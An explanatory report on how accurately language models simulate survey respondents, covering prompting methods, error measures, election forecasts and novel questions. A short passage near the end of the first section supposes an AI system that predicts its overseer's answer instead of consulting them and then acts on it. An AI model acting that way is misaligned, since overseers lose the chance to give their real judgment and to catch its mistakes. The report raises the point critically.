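# How Well Language Models Predict People's Answers to Settled and Novel Questions

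## What is a simulated respondent, and how is its accuracy measured?

A simulated respondent is a language model that a researcher has prompted to answer a survey as a particular person or population would. Language models learn to predict which words come next from enormous amounts of text, including news stories, political arguments and the published results of many opinion polls. A model may therefore have learned enough about who believes what to fill in a questionnaire. Social scientists use simulated respondents to try out questions and hypotheses before they pay for real interviews, and some polling and market research firms sell them as a substitute for interviews. The substitute appeals commercially because few people respond to pollsters. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), which covers four experiments at the polling firm Verasight,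 puts the share of Americans who will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts at roughly 0.5 to 2 percent.

How well a simulated respondent substitutes for a real one depends heavily on the question. A model has plenty of information to draw on for a settled question, which is one that pollsters have asked many times and on which most people hold a stable view. It has less for a novel question, although "novel" can mean several things.

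The method goes back to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) took thousands of real participants in American surveys and turned each one's background into a short first-person text, with details such as ideology, party, race and sex. In one test, they had the model complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability of each candidate's name. They called this silicon sampling, a name still in use. Newer models follow written instructions, so researchers can now ask for an answer directly, which they do in three main ways.

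### One question, three methods

American pollsters constantly ask people whether they approve of how Donald Trump is doing his job as president. The options are "approve", "disapprove" and "don't know".

The most literal method is to give the model a persona (a description of a person) and have it pick one answer. In their first experiment, Morris and colleagues listed the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents, wrote each list out as a paragraph, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini predict how such a person would respond. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which gives a country, a year, a profile and the answer options. The model must reply with the number of exactly one option and a sentence or two of reasoning. The researcher then counts the answers, so if the model picks "approve" for 430 of 1,000 personas,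 the estimate is 43 percent.

Asking a model for the most likely answer can hide disagreement among people who share a persona. If 60 out of 100 such people approve, a model with perfect information about that split would choose "approve" all 100 times, and the simulated results would leave out the 40 who disagree.

Asking each persona for probabilities avoids this. Verasight's fourth experiment, a pipeline codenamed THESEUS, worked this way. Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 adults from census records, used statistical models to predict each one's party, ideology and past vote, and gave the profiles to GPT-5.4. One profile describes a very liberal Black man between 45 and 64 in South Carolina, listed in the data as an independent, who did not vote in 2024 and gets his news from television. For each profile, GPT-5.4 gave a probability for every answer option, such as 65 percent approve, 30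 percent disapprove and 5 percent don't know. The national estimate is a weighted average of these probabilities across the 1,000 profiles. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller version of the same design, with 30 personas for each demographic group and an unweighted average.

In the third method, the researcher describes the population and asks the model directly for the percentage who would choose each answer, without using personas. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, told the model that it was estimating the results of real surveys and requested "the percentage of that group who chose each option", with web search switched off. For Trump approval, the model returns three percentages. In one variant of THESEUS, Morris and colleagues combined this method with personas by shifting every persona's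 probabilities until the national figure lay halfway between the persona estimate and a direct estimate.

A model's measured accuracy depends a good deal on how the researcher extracts its predictions. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three methods using total variation distance, which is the fraction of people who would have to change their answer for the predicted and real shares to agree. When GPT-4 wrote down percentages, the distance averaged 0.229. When it wrote out 30 sample answers, the distance was 0.278. Reading the raw probabilities of the answer letters, as earlier work had done, gave 0.550, which is worse than assuming that every option is equally popular (0.363). In a further test with a biased coin, the raw probabilities of "heads" and "tails" were badly wrong even though the prompt stated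 the bias, while the written percentages were close. So some of the poor results in early studies came from the extraction method, and those studies underestimated how well the models could predict answers.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated respondent that researchers build from one real person's earlier answers or interview, whereas a persona such as "Republican woman, 52, Ohio" fits many people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset for building digital twins. More than 2,000 people answered over 500 questions, and their answers go into the prompt. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses the backgrounds and pre-2023 answers of members of the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, to predict their later answers.

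The industry uses the term "digital twin" more loosely. Morris and colleagues use it in their title, but the man from South Carolina is a composite, with demographics from a census record and politics from a regression model, so there are no real answers to compare with his simulated ones. Only studies of twins in the strict sense, which have those real answers, can test whether a model predicts an individual rather than a type of person.

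### Four things to get right

A simulation can aim at four targets, and a hit on one is weak evidence of a hit on another.

The topline, the number reported in headlines, is the share of the whole population that chooses each answer. Subgroup shares are the same measure within one group, such as Democrats or people under 30. Suppose a country is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 10 percent of Democrats and 90 percent of Republicans approve of the president. The topline is 50 percent. A simulation that estimates approval at 25 percent among Democrats and 75 percent among Republicans would also produce a topline of 50 percent, despite being off by 15 points in each party. THESEUS showed a similar pattern across 16 questions, with an average error of 6.6 points on the topline but 13.8 points among Democrats.

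Another way to measure accuracy is to compare each simulated answer with the real person's answer. In Verasight's first experiment, the model's overall estimate of Trump approval was only about four points off, even though it predicted approval for around 20 percent of the people who actually disapproved. Errors in the other direction must have cancelled out most of these. Argyle and colleagues said from the start that they expected their simulated sample to match the human one in aggregate, but did not expect each simulated answer to match that of the person it was based on.

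The last target is spread, or how much people's answers differ. On a single question with fixed options, correct topline shares guarantee the correct overall spread. But the spread can still be wrong within groups, or when researchers add several answers into a score for each person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that their digital twins' average scores were quite close to those of the real people, but the twins' scores consistently varied less, which a comparison of averages alone would have missed.

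The method limits which targets a researcher can test. Asking a model directly for percentages can yield overall and subgroup estimates, but it produces no individual answers to score.

### Measuring the error

Researchers usually measure accuracy by mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between the predicted and real shares for each answer. If 40 percent of people approve, 57 percent disapprove and 3 percent don't know, and the simulation predicts 43, 54 and 3 percent, the gaps are 3, 3 and 0 points and the mean absolute error is 2 points.

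The measure makes errors look smaller on questions with many options, because each share is smaller and the average covers more of them. The largest error for THESEUS was 12.8 points, on a five-option question about how much people had heard about an American strike in Venezuela. Five gaps that average 12.8 points add up to 64, and about 32 in every 100 simulated people would have to change their answer to close them.

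Even two real polls would not match exactly, so a simulation's error should be compared with the error expected from a real poll. Morris and colleagues therefore compute a sampling floor, which is the error a real poll of a given size would show through chance alone. They drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from their survey data and measured how far each differed from the full results. In theory, the floor for 1,000 people is about 1.2 points on a question that splits 60/40. A simulation that misses by 2 points is nearly as accurate as a new poll, while a 10-point miss is too large to be due to chance.

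Predictions of individuals need a different benchmark, because people do not always give the same answer when asked again. The retest ceiling is how often they repeat their earlier answers. *Twin-2K-500* puts it at 81.72 percent, averaged over 17 tasks, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. This figure overstates how stable the differences between people are, because on many questions most people answer alike and can repeat an answer without it showing anything specific to them. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) corrects for this in the same dataset by subtracting each question's average answer. The correlation between people's two sets of answers, given about four weeks apart, is then 0.612. Under the paper's statistical model, this means that roughly 61 percent of the variation that sets a person apart from the average was stable over the month and the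 rest changed.

"Ceiling" is a slight misnomer, because a good prediction can beat a person's own consistency by a modest margin, though it cannot get near 100 percent. For example, someone who approves of the president on four days out of five will give matching answers on two random days 68 percent of the time, but a forecaster who always says "approve" will be right 80 percent of the time.

### Worth in respondents

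Bang and colleagues propose measuring a simulation by the number of randomly chosen people whose average answers would be as accurate as the model's prediction. Unlike the previous measures, this one lets a survey researcher estimate how many interviews a simulation could save.

The formula comes from ordinary sampling theory. Let V be the variance of one person's answer. To get it, take the share for each option, multiply it by one minus itself, and add up the results. For a 60/40 question that is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If a pollster interviews n random people, the expected squared error, summed over the options, is V/n. Let G be the model's own mean squared error, summed in the same way. Setting G equal to V/r and solving for r gives the worth:

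r = V / G

Suppose the model misses by 7 points on each of the two options. Then G is 0.07² + 0.07² = 0.0098, and the worth is 0.48 / 0.0098, or about 49 people. A few other cases for the same 60/40 question:

| Miss on each option | G | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.0008 | 600 |
| 4.9 points | 0.0048 | 100 |
| 7 points | 0.0098 | 49 |
| 12.8 points | 0.0328 | 15 |

Halving the error quadruples the equivalent sample size, because that size is inversely proportional to the square of the error. The last row uses the average error from the Venezuela question, but assumes a question with two options. The real question had five options, so the same average error would be equivalent to surveying at most about ten people.

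These single-question calculations are only illustrations. The measure should be averaged over many questions, because a model that happened to match one result exactly would be worth infinitely many people on that question. But the average hides how much the error varies between questions. The strongest model that Bang and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was worth about 23 people over 961 older survey questions. On half of those questions, its error was no larger than would be expected from 59 people, but the worst tenth of the questions produced half of its total squared error. Nobody knows in advance whether a new question will fall into that worst tenth.

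A common scale makes it possible to compare methods. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22.0 people when sixteen personas were averaged and 23.2 when it was asked directly. The corresponding figures were 16.0 and 20.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and 7.5 and 7.0 for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. Lee and colleagues found something similar with a different measure. The personas they built from people's film reviews or shopping histories generally did no better than a one-line description such as "You are Male". Elaborate personas therefore seem to add little accuracy for toplines and broad groups, so the reason to use them has to be something a direct request cannot supply, such as individual answers.

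### Three kinds of novelty

Researchers call a question "novel" or "out of sample" for at least three reasons.

A question may be unpolled, meaning that no results for it were public when developers trained the model. Verasight's example is a housing question that asked whether people would rather limit local zoning rules so that more homes are built or leave the rules alone. This definition is somewhat vague, because a model may well have seen polls on related questions.

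A question may be post-cutoff, meaning that it concerns an event after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. For example, on 3 January 2026 the United States carried out airstrikes in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Verasight's question described the strike, so the model had the basic facts but no record of how much attention the public had paid.

A question may also be unconsidered, meaning that most of the people asked have not yet formed a view. Morris and colleagues put statehood for Washington, DC, in this class. In their prompt to the model, they list it among topics that many Americans have never thought about, and suggest that 18 to 35 percent would answer "don't know" on such questions, compared with 2 to 5 percent for presidential approval.

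A question can have one of these properties without the others. Pollsters have asked about DC statehood for years, so it is neither unpolled nor post-cutoff, yet many people have no opinion on it. THESEUS missed it by 8.8 points. It missed by only 4.6 points on a much more recent question, whether the military operation against Iran was a good use of taxpayers' money. If newer questions were harder, the second error would have been larger. It was plausibly smaller because people who had never considered the operation already had strong feelings about the president who ordered it, and a model can infer those feelings from their party. Two questions prove very little, but they are reason enough not to use "new" to mean "hard to predict."

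### A forecast of opinion

Morris and colleagues conclude that simulated samples are "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". This would be true even if the predictions were excellent. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) defines a measurement as quantifying something that exists, whereas a forecast predicts an outcome that has not happened yet. For a simulated poll, that outcome is the result a real survey would give. If a scandal breaks overnight, real people's answers can change by morning, but the model's will not unless someone gives it the news. When Morris and colleagues did this, the predictions got worse on most questions because the personas all converged on the national picture in the briefing.

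Interviewing ten times as many people cuts a poll's chance error by about two thirds. But raising the number of THESEUS personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because every extra persona was based on the same model and had the same errors.

The distinction between polls and simulations is not entirely clear. Recht points out that pollsters adjust their raw results with predictive models of their own, and he doubts that the percentage of people who "agree" with something is a well-defined quantity. His doubt applies most to questions people haven't considered, where asking may create the opinion. Even so, a poll records what somebody actually answered. Courtney Kennedy, who heads survey methods at Pew, bases her objection to simulated respondents on this in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling (2026). She argues that even if AI comes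 to imitate people's answers more accurately, the point of a poll is to ask them.

The same distinction matters when an AI system is meant to follow the judgment of an overseer, the person it should consult, but predicts the overseer's answer instead of asking. The system is simulating a survey of one person, so an accurate topline doesn't help. If the overseer has never considered the question, there may be no settled answer to predict. And if the system acts on its prediction, nobody collects the real answer that would reveal a mistake. Bang and colleagues studied a similar case, in which models predicted which of several AI responses human raters would prefer. The predictions were as informative as the answers of 5 to 14 raters, but they were about how a group of at least 26 people would divide, not what any one of them would choose.

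## How accurate are the predictions on familiar partisan questions?

American politics is probably the easiest subject for a simulated respondent. Pollsters ask about the president and the next election every week, and most voters answer in line with their party. On these questions, models often come within a few points of the national result. They are less accurate for groups within the country, and their predictions before the 2026 midterms were less accurate than ordinary polls.

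### GPT-3 and three presidential elections

Argyle and colleagues asked whether GPT-3 had "algorithmic fidelity", which they define as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in real human groups. If churchgoing Americans are more conservative than others, simulated churchgoers should be more conservative too, and by a similar amount. A model could get the national total right without reproducing this difference.

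The researchers took their personas from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that interviews people around each presidential election. Each persona consisted of up to ten facts about one respondent: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether they discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state. GPT-3 completed a sentence about how the person had voted. To compare its predictions with individual votes, the researchers counted any probability above 50 percent for the Republican as a Republican vote. Pure independents, in the last column, are people who lean toward neither party.

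| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Individual votes matched | Matched among pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3 was most accurate when a person's party determined their answer. Its predictions matched the answers of 97 percent of strong partisans in 2012, 2016 and 2020. For people weakly attached to a party, the figure was 74 percent in 2012 and 2016 and 82 percent in 2020. For pure independents, its predictions were not much better than chance.

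The 2020 result is the most interesting because GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so the model could not have memorized how anyone voted. Its 89 percent match rate must come from something more general. But the test was easier than it sounds, because the personas came from people interviewed in 2020 and stated each person's party and ideology as of that year. The model didn't need to know that Joe Biden was the Democratic candidate, since the researchers also counted words like "democrat" and "liberal" as votes for him. The test shows that the link between party and vote was as strong in 2020 as in the training data, but not that GPT-3 could anticipate a change in opinion. The predicted Republican share was six points too high, the largest error of the three elections, even though the match rate for individuals was the highest.

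Argyle and colleagues also compared how strongly pairs of answers go together among real people and in the simulation, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1. In the 2016 data, the real and simulated figures differed by only 0.026 on average, but some pairs differed much more, in both directions. For example, the link between church attendance and ideology was 0.28 among real people and 0.12 in the simulation.

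### Answers without a persona, and with one

A persona that includes party gives the model most of the information needed to predict a vote. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested models without telling them whom to imitate. They put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, then compared the answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for near misses, such as "a fair amount" in place of "a great deal".

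None of the models resembled the public very closely, and every one of the 60 groups was more similar to the country as a whole than any model was. Models that had only learned to predict internet text came closest to moderates and people on low incomes. Several of OpenAI's models were trained further on human feedback, in which people judge a model's responses and developers adjust it toward the ones those people prefer. These models came closest to liberal, educated and well-off Americans. One of them, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 for similarity to liberals and 0.661 for similarity to the very conservative, and it put more than 99 percent of its probability on approval of Joe Biden. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. The people who gave the feedback may be part of the reason, at least for age, because OpenAI had reported that almost none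 of them were over 65.

Giving the models personas helped only a little. Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans. They tried three phrasings of the instruction and kept whichever worked best on each question. Most models' answers moved closer to the group's, but by a similar amount for every group, so the models still matched some groups much better than others.

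The scores probably understate the models' accuracy, because Santurkar and colleagues read the raw probabilities of the answer letters, which Meister and colleagues later found unreliable. The tilt toward liberals is harder to attribute to this method, because the same method produced the scores for every group.

### What has changed since

Newer models predict presidential approval and party vote more accurately, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from changes in method. FlowingData reports that in Verasight's first test, several models missed Trump approval and the congressional vote by 4 to 23 points. The best of them still overstated disapproval and almost never answered "don't know". By June 2026, THESEUS made only small errors on these questions, but it both used a newer model and asked for probabilities rather than single answers.

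In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two methods of predicting survey answers with the same model, GPT-4o-mini. They used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and split respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group and question, one method ran the model 20 times as an individual member of the group, and the other asked it once for the whole distribution of answers.

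The single request was closer to the real distribution in 77 percent of the 1,680 comparisons. It also cut the error in each group's average position by about 10 percent of the answer scale. The remaining error was nearly 15 percent of the scale, and it was larger for conservatives. Other things being equal, the error for a very conservative group was 6.5 percent of the scale larger than for moderates. Race and gender made almost no difference. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, since the survey's results came out seven months before the model's training cutoff.

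Predictions are no longer always worse for conservatives, though that pattern would fit the liberal tilt that Santurkar and colleagues found. THESEUS had an error of 11.7 points for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, both smaller than its error for Democrats. Morris and colleagues describe the model as pulling every group toward an even split, which makes the parties look more alike than they are. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents in Pew's own test tended instead to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal. Both results are possible because small differences between groups grow when every persona gives its single most likely answer and shrink when the model gives cautious probabilities. A simulated breakdown by party may therefore overstate or understate the real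 gap.

### Why party does most of the work

The simplest explanation for the good results is that party, ideology and past vote account for most of the variation in answers to partisan questions, and researchers usually include at least one of them in the persona. Argyle and colleagues tested this by removing facts from their 2016 personas. Party or ideology alone predicted votes fairly well, and party did so better. Including some other details, such as the person's state, made the predictions slightly worse. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, also found that adding administrative data and further attitudes to a persona does not always improve accuracy and can reduce it.

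Much of the remaining accuracy comes from averaging across groups, which shrinks errors about small ones. Suppose that 45 percent of adults are Democrats, 45 percent are Republicans and 10 percent are independents, and that the president's approval in these groups is 5, 85 and 35 percent. National approval is then 44 percent. A model that gets both parties right but puts independents at 60 percent will estimate 46.5 percent. It is off by 25 points for independents but by only 2.5 points for national approval. Most of the estimate's accuracy comes from using the right shares of Democrats and Republicans, which were taken from real surveys.

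For the most familiar questions, the model may only have to recall the answer, because thousands of published polls report the national result and often the split by party. Consistent with this, GPT-4o-mini appeared to do better than average in Gong and colleagues' study on questions about abortion, one of the most heavily polled subjects in the country.

A person's party predicts their vote better than their views on policy. Nearly all strong Republicans vote for the Republican candidate, but they disagree with one another about Medicaid and background checks for gun buyers. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an incomplete draft paper, tested a wide range of models on 30 policy questions that more than 17,000 Americans answered in 2021. The best models predicted about 72 percent of individual answers correctly. The paper's figures imply that always giving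 the more common answer would have been right about 57 percent of the time. The models therefore used some information from the personas, but their accuracy was well below the 85 to 89 percent that GPT-3 achieved on votes.

Shor and colleagues compared which traits predicted the real answers and which predicted the simulated ones. They found that the models relied too heavily on party, a result they call a partisan stereotype. It affected predictions for Republicans most. For all but one of the models, the typical error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats or independents. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the median error across the 30 questions was 29 points for Republicans, about 11 for Democrats, and 9 for the full sample.

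### Rare combinations and the order of details

If a model relies on party, it should struggle with people whose other traits suggest different views than their party does. This matters commercially because vendors often promote simulated respondents as a way to survey hard-to-reach groups. Shor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to simulate Black Republicans. The simulation picked the majority side on only half of the 30 issues, no better than chance, compared with 83 percent for white Republicans.

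The evidence is weaker than that contrast suggests. The model's average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 points for white Republicans, so by this measure it was slightly more accurate on the rarer group. Both results can be true if Black Republicans are more evenly divided on many issues, because a modest error is then enough to put the prediction on the wrong side. The survey also included only 121 Black Republicans, so their real percentages are uncertain by several points. On these numbers, the model can't be trusted to predict what either group thinks.

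Shor and colleagues also tested whether the estimates change with the order in which the persona lists a person's traits, which ought to make no difference. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo descriptions of the same 200 people 100 times, shuffling the traits each time. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest and lowest estimates were at least ten points apart. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 percent.

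These ranges compare the two most extreme results out of 100, so they exaggerate the variation a researcher would usually see. On most issues, the standard deviation between runs was around two points, which is comparable to the chance error in a modest poll. Pollsters know how to calculate and report that error, but the results of a simulation that uses one arbitrary order don't show how much error the order added. Shor and colleagues ran the shuffling test only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old.

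### The 2026 midterms

In every test above except the 2020 vote, the results existed, or could have existed, when developers trained the model. Forecasting an upcoming election avoids that problem. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published on 18 November 2026, covers 14 competitive races. For each state, the firm drew 1,000 personas from a detailed statistical profile of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. It asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. It fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

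| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between the two candidates' shares, so missing it by eight points means missing each candidate's share by about four. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives extra weight to large misses.

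Much of the simulation's disadvantage came from its lean. Squared error splits into a part due to the average lean and a part due to differences between states. Without the lean, the errors would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. The simulation was therefore not much worse than the polls at predicting which states were better for each party. Its bigger weakness was in predicting how good a year it was for Democrats overall, which could not be learned from the 2024 results.

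Compared with CNN's Voter Poll, the simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right but made them too small. Its largest errors were among people without firm party ties: young people, independents who leaned toward neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. This fits the party explanation, and GPT-3 showed the same weakness with pure independents in 2020.

Verasight sells surveys of human panels, so it benefits commercially when simulated polls lose, and it built the simulation that lost. The firm couldn't influence the election results, and it locked in its forecasts beforehand, but a company with the opposite incentive might have built a better simulation. Fourteen races are also a small sample, particularly since a national swing affects all of them at once, and the returns were still preliminary. The difference between nine and ten correct winners is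 too small to be meaningful. The simulation's larger average error is better evidence, but we can't tell from one election how big the gap normally is.

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) at the universities of Amsterdam and Oxford built a more elaborate simulation for the 2026 House elections. They gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news, then led them through the mental steps a person might take in answering a pollster. The simulation produced a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic details had produced estimates less favorable to Democrats, so the additions moved the estimate in the right direction but overshot the polling average by 10 points.

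This comparison is with polls, not the election result. If the House polls had the same lean as the Senate polls, the true error would be closer to six points than ten. Even so, in the same election year, Verasight's simulation was too Republican and the one from Amsterdam and Oxford was apparently too Democratic. Subtracting a few points from whichever party language models are supposed to favor would therefore not correct both.

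### A test in Chile

Outside the United States, models have fewer published polls to learn from, and American party labels don't help. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) used 1,482 face-to-face interviews from a Chilean survey from August and September 2024. It gave several models each person's region, age, sex, education, occupation and social class, and in a second version added political interest and ideology.

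Three different models predicted 94 percent of individual answers about trust in political parties correctly, but they almost certainly did so by predicting the same answer, presumably distrust, for every Chilean in the sample, without distinguishing between individuals. The three models also had identical scores on every other measure. One of these measures, precision, is the share of a model's predictions of a given answer that are right, averaged over the answers according to how common each one is. If a model gives the same answer for everybody and 94 percent of people really gave that answer, its precision will be 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, which is the score all three models received.

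Accuracy fell sharply when opinion was more divided. Thirteen models had accuracies between 44 and 55 percent when predicting how people would rate the country's economic situation. Adding ideology and political interest as inputs raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 53 to 55 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 49 to 44 percent. Accuracy was even lower on questions about democracy and about the economy's future.

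The problem persists in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares fast and slow ways of simulating respondents with GPT-5.4, in a country where this method has seldom been used. The fast way did at least as well, but both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the real one.

### What does a prediction add when polls are plentiful?

Anyone can look up the president's approval rating in a free average of recent polls, so a model that reproduces the same number from its training data adds no information. *AI polls are fake polls*, an essay on Nate Silver's website, argues that polling is "fundamentally a data collection process".

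A simulation could still be useful if its errors offset those of the polls. In the 2026 Senate races, both overestimated Republicans, so an even average would have been 4.75 points too Republican, a larger lean than the polls had alone. If the remaining state-by-state errors were unrelated, the overall error would have fallen from 6.4 points to about 6.2. If they were related, as seems likely when both depend on similar information about the electorate, the error would have fallen less or not at all.

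The case for simulations is stronger where polling data are scarce. A national poll of 1,000 people contains very few Black Republicans, and most House districts get few public polls or none. But the errors have also been largest for small groups and people without strong party ties. Low cost is an advantage for preliminary work. Argyle and colleagues spent only $29 on a test in which GPT-3 described Democrats and Republicans in a few words each.

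Gong and colleagues propose that pollsters rely on a language model where its expected error is small and interview people where it is large. They trained a statistical model to predict GPT-4o-mini's error from only the text of a question and a description of the group. On questions it had not seen, the statistical model explained about half of the variation in the error. The savings would depend on how many low-error questions lack good polls. Good polls already exist on abortion, where GPT-4o-mini seemed to do well.

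## What happens when the question is new?

Simulated respondents would be most useful on questions that nobody has polled yet. Several studies have tested familiar and new questions with the same model, personas and prompt, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the questions. The errors were often much larger on new questions, though some new questions were easy to predict and some familiar ones were hard.

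### Old patterns and a new war

*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) compared answers from the version of GPT-3.5 that ran ChatGPT with people's answers to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, the survey that Gong and colleagues later used. The model's training data ended in September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

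The prompt asked for a short letter to the editor from, for example, a liberal man under 30, with a number at the top for his position on the issue. For each of seven issues, the researchers collected 100 letters for each of 80 combinations of ideology, age, gender and race. The 56,000 letters cost about $18 in total. The researchers picked issues on which age or gender mattered a good deal and ideology mattered less than usual, because party-line issues would have been too easy. They also dropped "not sure" answers from the real survey, so the test covered only people who had a view.

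The model reproduced the differences between ideological groups well on issues such as abortion bans and approval of the Supreme Court, with correlations typically above 0.85. It was much worse at differences by age, race and gender. It failed to reproduce even the ideological differences on Ukraine, because it carried over divisions from older issues that did not fit the new one.

The survey asked whether the United States should stay out of the conflict. The question mentioned Russia's 2022 invasion, but the model had no record of how Americans had reacted to it. The model probably relied instead on similar arguments in its training data, including years of debate about American military action abroad, especially the Iraq war, which Republicans supported much more than Democrats did. A model that follows this pattern will answer that the country should stay out when given a liberal persona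 and that it should get involved when given a conservative one. By late 2022, however, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want the country to stay out.

An event after the cutoff doesn't always cause this problem. In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right to abortion. The model had no data on the ruling either, yet abortion and the Court were among the topics it predicted well. The ruling probably pushed liberals and conservatives further in the directions they already leaned, so the old pattern still held.

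A model can also rely on a pattern from the wrong country. In *Ideology and Policy Preferences in Synthetic Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer ten questions about labor policy in South Korea as personas with a given age, gender, level of education and ideology. The real answers came from 2,000 people surveyed in March 2024, after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have memorized them. Two of the questions asked whether the country needs a later retirement age because its population is aging, and whether recent increases in the minimum wage had reduced employment. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

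| Ideology | Later retirement, survey | Later retirement, simulated | Wage rise cut jobs, survey | Wage rise cut jobs, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 78.6 | 99.7 | 45.2 | 0 |
| Somewhat liberal | 77.7 | 97.7 | 47.5 | 28.1 |
| Moderate | 78.5 | 85.0 | 62.3 | 95.3 |
| Somewhat conservative | 73.4 | 8.1 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Very conservative | 87.8 | 0.1 | 87.8 | 100 |

The researchers' figures on retirement conflict with their conclusion that the model exaggerates ideology most on politically charged issues such as the minimum wage. Koreans of every ideology supported a later retirement age, but the simulated answers ranged from near-unanimous support on the left to near-unanimous opposition on the right. The groups at the two ends contain fewer than 50 real people each, but the "somewhat conservative" group has 402, and the simulation's estimate for that group was off by 65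 points.

The overall figure shows little of this error. When the simulated groups are weighted by their real sizes, about 70 percent support later retirement, compared with 77.6 percent in the survey, because the overestimates for liberals and moderates cancel most of the underestimate for conservatives. Lee, Park and colleagues suspect that the model applied assumptions about left and right that come largely from the United States.

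### A housing question with no clear party line

Verasight's zoning question, which had not been polled before, came from the "Abundance Agenda", a set of American proposals for building more homes and infrastructure. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, included it in the firm's first experiment. The best model in that experiment was GPT-4o-mini, whose estimates of Trump's approval were off by an average of only four points.

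| Answer | Survey | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep local zoning rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The average error here is about 21 points, and the simulation puts the wrong side ahead. A politician who relied on it would have thought a majority wanted to limit zoning rules, when little more than a quarter did.

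Much of the "don't know" share is missing because the model was asked for each persona's single most likely answer, which hid less common ones. That doesn't explain why the wrong side leads in the simulation. Among real respondents who had a view, 61 percent wanted to keep the rules, compared with 41 percent of the simulated ones. If opinion was similar across types of people, choosing the most likely answer should have exaggerated the more popular option's lead. Instead the less popular option won, so the model was probably wrong about which side people favored. Morris writes that the model exaggerated both sides, but its share for keeping the rules was two points too low when unsure respondents are counted. The simulation in effect moved everyone who was unsure, and a few others, to the side of building more homes.

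This one question can't show how often a simulation picks the wrong side. Simulations weren't always accurate on familiar subjects either. Verasight's second report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, records an error of 11.3 points on immigration, one of the most discussed subjects in American politics, even with GPT-5 and extra information about each person.

### Fifty-two questions from other researchers

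*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes a later test in which Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. This made it harder for the firm to pick questions the model would answer badly. Verasight put the questions to 2,000 American adults in December 2025 and had GPT-5.2 answer as each of those people, using personas that included ideology, party and 2024 vote as well as demographics. The subjects ranged from meal-delivery apps to the state of democracy, and one question asked which animals people thought they could beat in an unarmed fight.

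The animal question let people select several answers, and the model did so badly on questions of this type that Morris and Leff left them out of the main results. The simulation never selected 24 of the 77 answer options, including one that 40 percent of real respondents chose.

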